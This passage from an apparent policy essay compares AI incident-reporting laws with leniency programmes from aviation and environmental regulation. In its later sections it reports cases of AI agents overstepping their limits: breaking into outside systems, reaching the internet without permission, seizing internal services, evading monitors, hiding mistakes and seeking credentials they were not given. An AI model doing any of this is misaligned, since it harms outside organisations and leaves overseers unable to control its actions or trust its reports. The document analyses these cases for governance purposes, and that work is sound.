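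Companies also look for gaps in a duty to report. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13 percent in states that closed this gap. Car manufacturers also exploited vague rules about safety defects. One denied that a problem was safety-related and later recalled its cars for it.

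Voluntary systems are better suited to close calls, which are far more common than accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. A law that required a report of every close call would be hard to enforce, because often only the person who made the mistake knows about it. Voluntary systems therefore tend to offer confidentiality and some protection from liability. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not order the reports to be disclosed, though some might not follow through.

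Protecting people from punishment isn't always enough to make a reporting system work. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation system for railway workers and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. Unlike pilots, who can write to NASA without asking their airline, railway workers can use the scheme only if their employer has joined. Promising employees protection has little effect if their employer can keep them out of the scheme, which is one reason to be cautious about the frequent suggestion that AI companies should have a system like aviation's.

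### The facts that forgiveness misses

Forgiveness can bring regulators many reports of problems such as pilots' honest mistakes and companies' missing forms. Regulators would seldom find these problems on their own, and the people who report them usually have little to lose once the regulator waives the penalty. The evidence is strongest for individuals' close calls in aviation, judging by the number of reports, and for routine violations at companies that already had good records.

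Forgiveness is less effective at drawing out facts that would be expensive to admit, such as a factory's decision to operate without pollution controls, because waiving the fine doesn't pay for the equipment. Neither the EPA nor the FAA forgives deliberate violations by a company's leaders, and the EPA also excludes violations that caused serious harm. These exclusions protect deterrence, but they mean that regulators must learn about the worst cases through compulsory reports, inspections and informants. Southwest, for example, volunteered that it had missed the inspections, but Congress learned from two inspectors that the planes had kept flying.

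## Which AI laws require reports, and do any reward them?

Three US states and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain dangerous incidents. None of these laws promises a developer a lower penalty for reporting early.

The first of the state laws, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act has required incident reports since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce that duty until August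 2026.

Such duties are still unusual. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about close calls.

### Who must report, and how fast

The state laws share most of their wording. They apply to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, above $500 million in the previous year. The EU duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default are those trained using more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US threshold.

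| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
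| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Confidential under the Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

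In all three states, the penalty for failing to report applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up that has raised billions but earns little must also report, though the laws set no penalty if it doesn't.

California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. The law does not define that word, so a developer could argue that it discovered nothing until it finished investigating. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever comes first. Illinois uses the same reasonable-belief test, which resembles the EPA's rule for its 21-day deadline. A first report to any of these states can be short, and the developer can amend it later.

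The EU text, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* reproduces, sets no reporting deadline in days. The deadlines come from a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists a deadline of two days for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A developer must report such a disruption even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused it, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

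The code also requires much more detail than the states do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the chain of events, the harm, the model's involvement and the root cause among the required contents of a report. Developers must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A company that has not signed the code can comply by other means, so it has no fixed deadline.

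### Most reportable incidents involve harm

The three state laws define a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers that determine a model's outputs, and anyone who has them can run the model.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
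- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. An unsupervised AI cyberattack that did $200 million of damage and injured nobody might not be reportable, because the damage is below the threshold.

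The deception category is the only one that does not require harm. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under these laws until somebody was hurt. The developer also would not have to file an incident report if a test showed that its model could help build a biological weapon.

California legislators considered a broader reporting duty. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the July 2025 version of the bill, which would have required developers to report any theft of weights, whether or not it hurt anyone, and any deception to subvert the developer's controls outside a test. That version defined "dangerous capability" only as part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so developers would not have had to report finding one either. Legislators later limited some categories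 to incidents that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. New York also reduced its maximum penalty, which was $10 million in the version of the RAISE Act it first enacted, in the New York General Business Law's *§ 1422*.

Requiring reports only when harm occurs makes the duty easier to apply, since a developer can tell whether someone was injured more readily than whether a strange output was dangerous. It also keeps the agencies from receiving many trivial reports. But the states will miss most close calls, the events that aviation regulators work hardest to get reports of.

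The EU definition of a serious incident also depends largely on harm. It covers death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious damage to health, property or the environment. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, so a company that has signed it would probably have to report the theft of model weights within five days. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance covers reporting incidents with high-risk AI systems, but not the separate duty for general-purpose models.

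### Test results go through other channels

Governments can still learn about dangerous capabilities, but usually more slowly. When a large frontier developer releases a new model, the state laws require it to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Normally every three months, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. In California the developer can choose a different schedule if it is reasonable, but in New York and Illinois the state must agree to the change.

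Suppose a California developer on the three-month schedule sends its summary on April 1 and learns on April 2 that an unreleased model can plan a devastating cyberattack. It doesn't have to tell the state until July, unless it releases the model sooner.

Developers also have to send summaries only if they have made an assessment, which could create the incentive Arlen described not to investigate. The state laws partly guard against this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess these risks. A developer can face a penalty for not following its framework, but it writes the framework itself, so it largely decides how thoroughly it has to investigate. Illinois does not require a framework until 2028.

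In the EU, a developer that has signed the code must give the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. The report covers dangerous capabilities even if they haven't caused harm, but it is required only for release, so a developer that found such a capability could keep using the model internally without sending the report.

### Could a report be used against the developer?

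None of the three state laws includes use protection, so they do not stop the state from using an incident report as evidence. They also do not stop an injured person's lawyers from demanding the developer's own copy in a lawsuit. They do keep the reports out of public records, so a journalist cannot get one from the agency.

The enforcer's access to the reports varies by state. In Illinois, they go directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for penalties. New York's office must consider passing them to the attorney general. California's emergency office may share them with other state agencies and the federal government, but must first weigh risks to trade secrets, security and public safety.

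A report of an incident may reveal a violation of these laws, even though the incident itself is not one. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that two people will approve every transfer of model weights. Thieves steal the weights, somebody is hurt as a result, and the developer discloses in its report that it had stopped requiring the second approval. The developer has met its duty to report but has given the state evidence that it broke its framework, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million in California.

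A developer that volunteers information may have less protection from public disclosure than one that is required to report. The public records exemptions cover reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of internal risk. A letter about a close call or a newly discovered capability may not fall into either category, so the developer would have to rely on other exemptions, such as those for trade secrets. California and Illinois encourage developers to report critical safety incidents involving less powerful models, but offer them nothing in return.

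According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, EU officials must keep the information they receive confidential, and the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But this does not give developers use protection, so the Commission could still investigate what they report.

### Does reporting early lower the penalty?

The state laws name only the severity of the violation as a factor in setting the penalty. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) also raises the maximum for a repeated violation. An attorney general could decide not to sue a developer that came forward, and a court might consider a violation less severe if the developer admitted it promptly, but developers cannot count on either.

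When national authorities fine companies under Article 99 of the EU's AI Act, for example over high-risk AI systems, they consider whether the company itself notified them of the violation. Article 101, which covers the Commission's fines on providers of general-purpose models, does not include this factor. It refers to the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, and to any commitments the company made in a code of practice. A provider that stays silent about a violation for longer could therefore face a larger fine, but the Act does not promise it a smaller one for coming forward.

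The larger the penalty, the more a promise of leniency could be worth. Suppose an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers if it became public, and that reporting it would make it public. In California, the developer would lose $20 million by reporting, or $21 million, including a $1 million penalty, if it stayed silent and was caught. Counting only these costs, it should report only if it thinks the chance of being caught is above about 95 percent. With the maximum EU fine, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover, the threshold would be about 3 percent.

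Confidentiality could make up for a small fine. If it kept the cost of reporting to $2 million, the California threshold would fall to about 10 percent. This depends on the agency keeping the report confidential and on injured people not learning about the incident another way.

Employees can also raise the chance of detection. The California and Illinois laws forbid frontier developers from punishing safety staff who tell the authorities about a violation or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. New York's law has no such rule. The Justice Department's programmes for corporate crime and antitrust offer whistleblowers financial rewards, but none of the three state laws does.

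Outsiders will not know how many incidents developers report until the states publish their first annual summaries. California's is due in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. All three will omit the developers' names.

### A federal bill with use protection

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a much broader duty in the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). He introduced it on June 25, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). Developers would have to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that a reportable event has occurred. The secretary would decide which models the duty covers.

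Moran's list includes dangerous capabilities as well as incidents. A developer would have to report that a model could materially help someone attack critical infrastructure or build a biological weapon, or that it could greatly speed up AI research with serious implications for security. It would also have to report close calls in which only luck or an outsider's actions prevented serious danger.

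The table applies the state laws, the EU rules and Moran's bill to five hypothetical events. The EU column assumes that the developer has signed the code.

| Event | State laws | EU Act and code | Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer loses control of a model, and it seriously injures someone | Report | Report | Report |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Probably a report within 5 days | Report |
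| In ordinary use, a model hides its actions from the developer's monitors | Report only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No incident report unless serious harm follows | Report |
| A test shows that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon | Summary later, or on release | Model report before release | Report |
| A user gets dangerous weapon instructions, but police happen to arrest him before he can use them | No report | No report | Report |

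In exchange for the broader duty, the bill offers use protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case, and no government could use the information in it to regulate or penalize the developer. Material the developer created only to prepare the report would have the same protection in court. The developer could still face a case built on evidence from other sources, such as server logs it kept for its own purposes.

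This is close to the safeguard that Arlen and Kraakman doubted companies would trust. Like their version, it protects the company but not its employees, so a manager who ignored a warning could still have reason to oppose reporting.

The protection also has an exception that could be hard to apply. Agencies could use the information to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, but not to regulate the developer. If a report described a model that could design a pathogen, an order restricting access to the model might count as either prevention or regulation.

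The maximum penalty would be $2 million for each day of a continuing violation, so a report ten days late could bring a penalty of up to $20 million. The secretary would have to consider the developer's good-faith efforts to comply and its degree of culpability. A developer that reported late but honestly could therefore cite these factors to ask for a smaller penalty, while the state laws state no such ground. But the use protection would not apply in a case about the reporting duty, so a late report could be used as evidence that the developer missed the deadline.

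Federal reports might also replace some state ones. California and New York can let developers comply by following a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict. Illinois can do so only if the federal regime also requires independent audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Moran's bill doesn't require them.

### Other proposals in Congress

Earlier in June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had already released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 15 days. It would also stop states for three years from enforcing laws on AI development. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that Moran thought a separate reporting bill could win support from both parties and pass sooner than the broader bill.

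A narrower bill by Obernolte, H.R. 9363, comes closest to the aviation model. It would set up a federal centre to receive voluntary reports and bar the use of that information to regulate the developers that supplied it. By late July 2026, the House Science Committee had approved it by 29 votes to 0. The bill protects reports but offers no leniency, because the centre would have no power to punish anyone. The bill would also expire after five years, and a developer might worry that the confidentiality of its old reports would expire too.

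Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from certain lawsuits if they publish how their models are designed to behave and where they are known to fail. The protection would cover lawsuits by clients who were harmed when a doctor, lawyer or other professional used an AI product that made an error. Developers would have to update the published documents within 30 days of discovering a significant new failure, and they would lose the protection for reckless or deliberate misconduct.

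The RISE Act addresses collateral costs, but it rewards publishing a model's weaknesses, not reporting incidents to the government. It also covers only harm that occurs through a professional's work. A developer worried about stolen weights or a model that could help build weapons would gain little from it.

The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any of these bills that has not passed by then will lapse, and supporters would have to introduce it again.

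### What compulsion leaves for leniency

As laws require developers to report more, fewer of their reports can earn credit for being voluntary. If thieves copied a model's weights without hurting anyone, the developer's report to California would be voluntary today. Moran's bill would require the developer to report the theft to the federal government within a week. The Justice Department's exclusion for required reports would probably not apply to either disclosure, because it now covers only duties to report to that department.

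The gaps in the state laws also leave little room for leniency. A developer that finds a dangerous capability or suffers a theft may have broken no law, so there may be no fine to waive. Regulators could instead offer to keep the developer's report confidential or not to use it against the developer.

The state laws do not require developers to report breaches of their own safety frameworks, even though these breaches are violations, so reporting one could be a fully voluntary self-disclosure. A state attorney general could publish a policy of seeking smaller penalties from developers that admit such breaches and correct them. From 2028, independent auditors in Illinois will have to describe any material departures from the framework rules, and the attorney general will receive a redacted copy of their report. Developers there would then have more reason to disclose breaches before an audit.

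Leniency could also apply to mandatory reports that are late or incomplete. Suppose a California developer realizes on day 40, after the 15-day deadline has passed, that it wrongly decided an incident was not reportable. The maximum penalty is $1 million whether it reports now or never. If the attorney general promised to seek no more than $100,000 from developers that corrected such mistakes unprompted, a developer considering only the fine should report if it thought its chance of being caught was above 10 percent. The discount would have to shrink as the delay grew, or developers might treat the deadline as optional.

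## What have AI developers disclosed, and what followed?

No state has yet published a summary of reported incidents, so the record for 2026 comes from company statements, journalists, outside researchers and officials. Most of it concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both companies were running AI agents, which are models that can operate computers and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of each company's agents interfered with other people's websites or computer systems.

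### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, using computers it meant to keep off the internet. Between July 11 and 13, agents in those tests broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part.

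Hugging Face discovered the breach itself and announced on July 16 that unknown autonomous agents had attacked it. OpenAI's August technical report shows what OpenAI had seen by then and what it did.

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
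| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Staff on call traced the activity to a test and advised that it need not stop |
| July 4–7 | An internal service failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | It took the service offline, told the software's maker about the flaw and resumed testing |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced the breach | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
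| July 19 | A monitoring tool raised another alert | It began an investigation and started stopping the tests |
| July 20 | Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved | It told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | | It told the public |

OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' part in the breach one day after recognizing it. But it learned on July 20 that Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so Hugging Face might soon have traced the attack without help. A company in that position gives up little by coming forward. The case therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if nobody else had been close to finding out.

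The earlier delay seems to have happened mostly because OpenAI did not understand the warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that when the company resumed testing in July, it did not yet understand what the agents' messages and internet access meant. Its technical report acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. By either account, people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem weeks before anyone there could have reported all of it.

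*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first announcement as a basic overview that left out many of the agents' actions and any failures in OpenAI's controls. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, one of its founders, called for more detail. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company was still investigating, and a spokesperson promised a technical report after the review. The 37-page report came out on August 26, five weeks after the first announcement.

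OpenAI also asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. According to Fortune (2026), it limited them to events between July 7 and 13. That period excluded the warnings of May and June and the July 19 incident, in which agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI covered the warnings and the incident in its own report, but readers have only the company's account of what it knew beforehand.

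*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the reviewers had only a few days at OpenAI's offices. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the developer for access and want to stay on good terms with it. To deal with partial confessions, Kaplow and Shavell proposed that the enforcer examine some of the companies that confess, but a reviewer can't do that job if the company sets the scope of the review.

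### The wiki that OpenAI classed as research

Another case began before the Hugging Face breach but became public later. On May 24, OpenAI's agents started writing to DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers that anyone could edit. They left about 17,000 posts, many sharing answers to the tasks OpenAI had set, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A moderator noticed in June and began deleting the pages. On June 21, someone browsed the site from OpenAI's network in San Francisco, and the posts stopped the next day.

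Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the episode from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on September 4, the day Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about it for weeks. OpenAI confirmed it on September 5, 76 days after the visit from its network.

The visit suggests that somebody at OpenAI knew about the posts in June, but not that any senior manager did. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the officials learned of them only "weeks" before September and kept quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to say nothing. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but as Nolan describes the two statements, that denial does not address the allegation about executives.

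OpenAI said it had handled the wiki posts as a research matter. It had treated misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what people intended, as something to describe in research publications, and it thought the posts resembled behaviour it had already written about. The Hugging Face breach had compromised two companies' security, so the security team handled it and applied its own disclosure rules.

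This distinction has some merit, since anyone may edit an open wiki and nobody had to break into it. But the label reflected how the posts looked to OpenAI. The moderator deleting them saw an intrusion by an unidentified outsider, and OpenAI's classification left the researchers to identify the source.

The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the wiki episode does not fit cleanly into any of the reporting categories in the EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. OpenAI still sent the European Commission an incident report about the wiki. The Commission confirmed this on September 7 but would not say when the report arrived.

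If OpenAI sent the report before September 4, it told the Commission, but not the public, about something it may not have had to report. That would suggest that developers are more willing to report confidentially than publicly. If it sent the report afterwards, it was only telling the Commission what newspapers had already printed.

After the Hugging Face breach, US Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had also written to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer their questions.

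### What OpenAI's framework commits it to

On September 16, eleven days after confirming the wiki episode, OpenAI published a procedure for disclosing misalignment. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, set out its terms. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then review it and place it on one of three tracks:

- **Ready for disclosure:** OpenAI will report the case publicly within six business days.
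- **Minor investigation:** it will report within 12 business days.
- **Larger investigation:** it will take longer. This track is generally for complex cases involving third parties.

OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating. It says it will lean towards disclosure when it is unsure how much an incident matters, and that employees whose request for disclosure fails can take it to senior leadership. Security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. (Responsible disclosure means giving the owner of flawed software time to fix it before describing the flaw in public.)

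Suppose the framework had been in force in June, an employee had flagged the wiki posts on June 22, and the deadline ran from that day. On the middle track, OpenAI would have told the public by about July 9, eight weeks before Reuters did and two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI could have chosen the slowest track because the wiki belonged to a third party, and the Hugging Face breach would almost certainly have gone on that track too. The firm deadlines therefore apply mainly to incidents that stay inside the company, which outsiders are least likely to discover. Incidents like the two that prompted the framework may have no firm deadline.

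OpenAI decides which track a case belongs on, and it can change the framework when it likes. Before the framework's publication, Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that expanding the law would be more durable. He also noted that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events.

OpenAI released six incident reports along with its framework. They describe models that hid mistakes, looked for credentials nobody had given them, uploaded files to public websites and passed messages between tasks that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the behaviour as observed in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025. Both could be right if OpenAI found some of the older cases when it searched its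 records after the Hugging Face breach.

These six reports are better evidence of voluntary disclosure than the earlier announcements, because no journalist or victim is known to have forced them. But they came less than two weeks after an embarrassing exposure, when OpenAI had promised to be more open and several governments were asking questions.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published earlier, on July 20, is a better example of voluntary self-disclosure. It described failures that staff had seen while using an unreleased model and explained that the company had paused access to the model while adding safeguards. OpenAI happened to publish the post on the day it linked its agents to Hugging Face, but the post concerned problems that the company had found and dealt with itself.

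### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic also disclosed break-ins from the summer. It said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organizations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

On October 9, Anthropic published a broader account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In tests and in internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

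In July, a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The site's operators marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little of anyone's time. The police were angry that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, and called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

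Those two months include the time Anthropic took to notice what had happened. If it took seven weeks to find the tip and one week to tell the police, the main fault was in its monitoring. If it found the tip in a week and then waited, the fault was in its decision to report. Offering lighter treatment to companies that report promptly could directly shorten only the time between finding a problem and reporting it, though it might also give them more reason to look for problems.

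The police were also best placed to judge whether the tip mattered. Anthropic, like OpenAI with the wiki, was judging how serious an incident was when it affected someone else.

### How the authorities responded

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, after the Hugging Face breach. Both companies voluntarily gave it documents. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Stanciuc adds that the Commission wanted more detail about the break-ins and wanted to know whether they had affected any organizations in the EU.

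On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

It is unclear whether the Commission has a case, because the AI Act exempts research and both sets of break-ins happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the inquiries raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the EU reporting duty may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part, which could give the Commission a way around that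 limit. Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report mentions another theory, that the incidents amounted to a failure to assess risks during internal research. On that theory, the violation would be the poor preparation before the break-in, which even a prompt report would not cure.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the FTC had begun the inquiry in the summer and was seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic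 warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it may be interested in whether the companies' public safety claims were true. A developer's frank account of a failure can become evidence that an earlier, more confident statement misled customers. A company that broke a published promise to disclose incidents within six business days could also face a complaint for breaking it.

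State officials have concentrated on the Hugging Face breach. Fifteen states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about it, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating the breach by early September. A demand to preserve evidence often comes before a lawsuit but doesn't commit anyone to bringing one.

### Did speaking up bring the investigations?

Both companies disclosed incidents and came under investigation. This is only weak evidence that disclosure is dangerous, though another developer's lawyers might conclude from it that it is.

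Hugging Face announced its breach five days before OpenAI came forward, and Hugging Face's evidence already pointed to an OpenAI server. A break-in at a well-known company by autonomous software would have drawn investigators no matter who announced it. OpenAI's statement identified the source sooner, so it probably affected when the inquiries began more than whether they did.

The authorities' choice of targets also suggests that they were reacting to the incidents rather than to the disclosures. The EU inquiries reportedly focus on the break-ins at outside organizations, and the states' demands concern Hugging Face. The failures that OpenAI voluntarily disclosed on July 20 and September 16 have drawn no comparable publicly known response, though they would have been easy targets if admitting a problem were enough to start an investigation.

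New powers and general concern about AI may also explain part of it. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the first requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The topics she listed included security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. This looks like an inspection of the whole industry. The FTC also sent demands to people at companies other than the two that had disclosed break-ins.

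Anthropic's case is the best evidence on the other side. Hugging Face was the first to announce the attack on it, but none of Anthropic's three victims is known to have done the same. If the authorities learned of those break-ins only from Anthropic, its disclosure may well have led to an investigation that it could have avoided by staying silent. Constantin's account also suggests that volunteering documents to the AI Office did not spare either company a formal request, though it may have narrowed the request.

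We cannot tell whether developers fared better by disclosing than they would have by staying silent. We would need to compare them with a developer whose agents broke into another organization's systems and who stayed silent and was never caught. If such a developer exists, it is missing from the record because nobody is investigating it.

What other developers believe caused the investigations may affect future reporting more than the actual cause does. A company deciding whether to report will notice that the two most prominent companies to disclose are both answering subpoenas.

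### Credit received and reasons given

No authority is known to have said it would treat either company more leniently for reporting. The inquiries remain open, so a settlement could still include credit for reporting. But the Commission is reportedly preparing the same step against both companies, so there is no sign yet that it distinguishes a developer that disclosed after its victim did from one that may have disclosed first.

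The praise has come from commentators. The Substack newsletter thezvi gave OpenAI "kudos" for the July 20 post and for taking the model offline. It also reported that OpenAI had kept the post off its official account because it worried that people would see it as self-promotional hype. This risk is unusual; a factory reporting a chemical leak doesn't face it, but an AI developer does because a report that its model is dangerous can sound like an advertisement for how powerful the model is.

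The companies' stated reasons for disclosing have little to do with penalties. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that no industry-wide disclosure standard existed and that the company was acting voluntarily because it thought sharing what it was learning was important. He hoped the framework would inform shared standards and regulation. A developer that expects regulation also has a commercial reason to want this, because rules based on its own framework are likely to suit it.

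OpenAI has similarly explained its silences by saying that it was still investigating, that it regarded the behaviour as a research matter, or that no standard specified what to report. It has not mentioned fear of fines or lawsuits, but a company that had kept quiet for that reason would be unlikely to say so, especially while regulators were asking questions. The employees' account to Reuters, if accurate, suggests a motive closer to embarrassment, since executives were already managing one crisis and did not want another.

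OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode in September, seven weeks after it announced the Hugging Face breach. It said then that it was still notifying parties that its models had affected in less significant ways.

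## Would promised leniency make AI developers report first?

Promised leniency would probably lead AI developers to report first only when they have committed a violation that carries a large fine and that somebody else is likely to uncover. The fines in the state laws are too small for a waiver to matter much. A developer that finds a dangerous capability in its model usually hasn't broken any law, so there is no fine to waive.

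### Two discoveries in one week

Suppose a developer with a turnover of $20 billion makes two discoveries in the same week. First, it learns that one of its released agents broke into a hospital's computers while working on a customer's task and caused a failure that injured a patient. The developer's staff had switched off a safeguard that its published safety framework promised. Second, an internal test shows that its next model could help a novice build a biological weapon.

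The developer must report the break-in, and switching off the safeguard was a violation that carries a fine. The weapon finding breaks no law.

In this example, reporting either discovery would delay the next model by four weeks, at an assumed cost of $50 million in lost profit per week, or $200 million in total. A developer far ahead of its rivals might lose much less, and one about to lose a large customer might lose more. The example leaves out legal fees and lawsuits for now, and counts a euro as a dollar.

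A developer that reports the break-in and gets a full waiver loses $200 million from the delay. If it stays silent and the authorities find out, it also loses the fine. A full waiver is therefore worth at most the fine multiplied by the probability of detection. Reporting saves money only if this exceeds the expected extra delay cost, which is $200 million multiplied by the probability that the break-in would have gone undetected. The table shows both amounts in millions of dollars.

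| Detection probability | Value of waiving a $1 million state fine | Value of waiving a €600 million EU fine | Extra delay cost from reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 60 | 180 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 180 | 140 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 360 | 80 |

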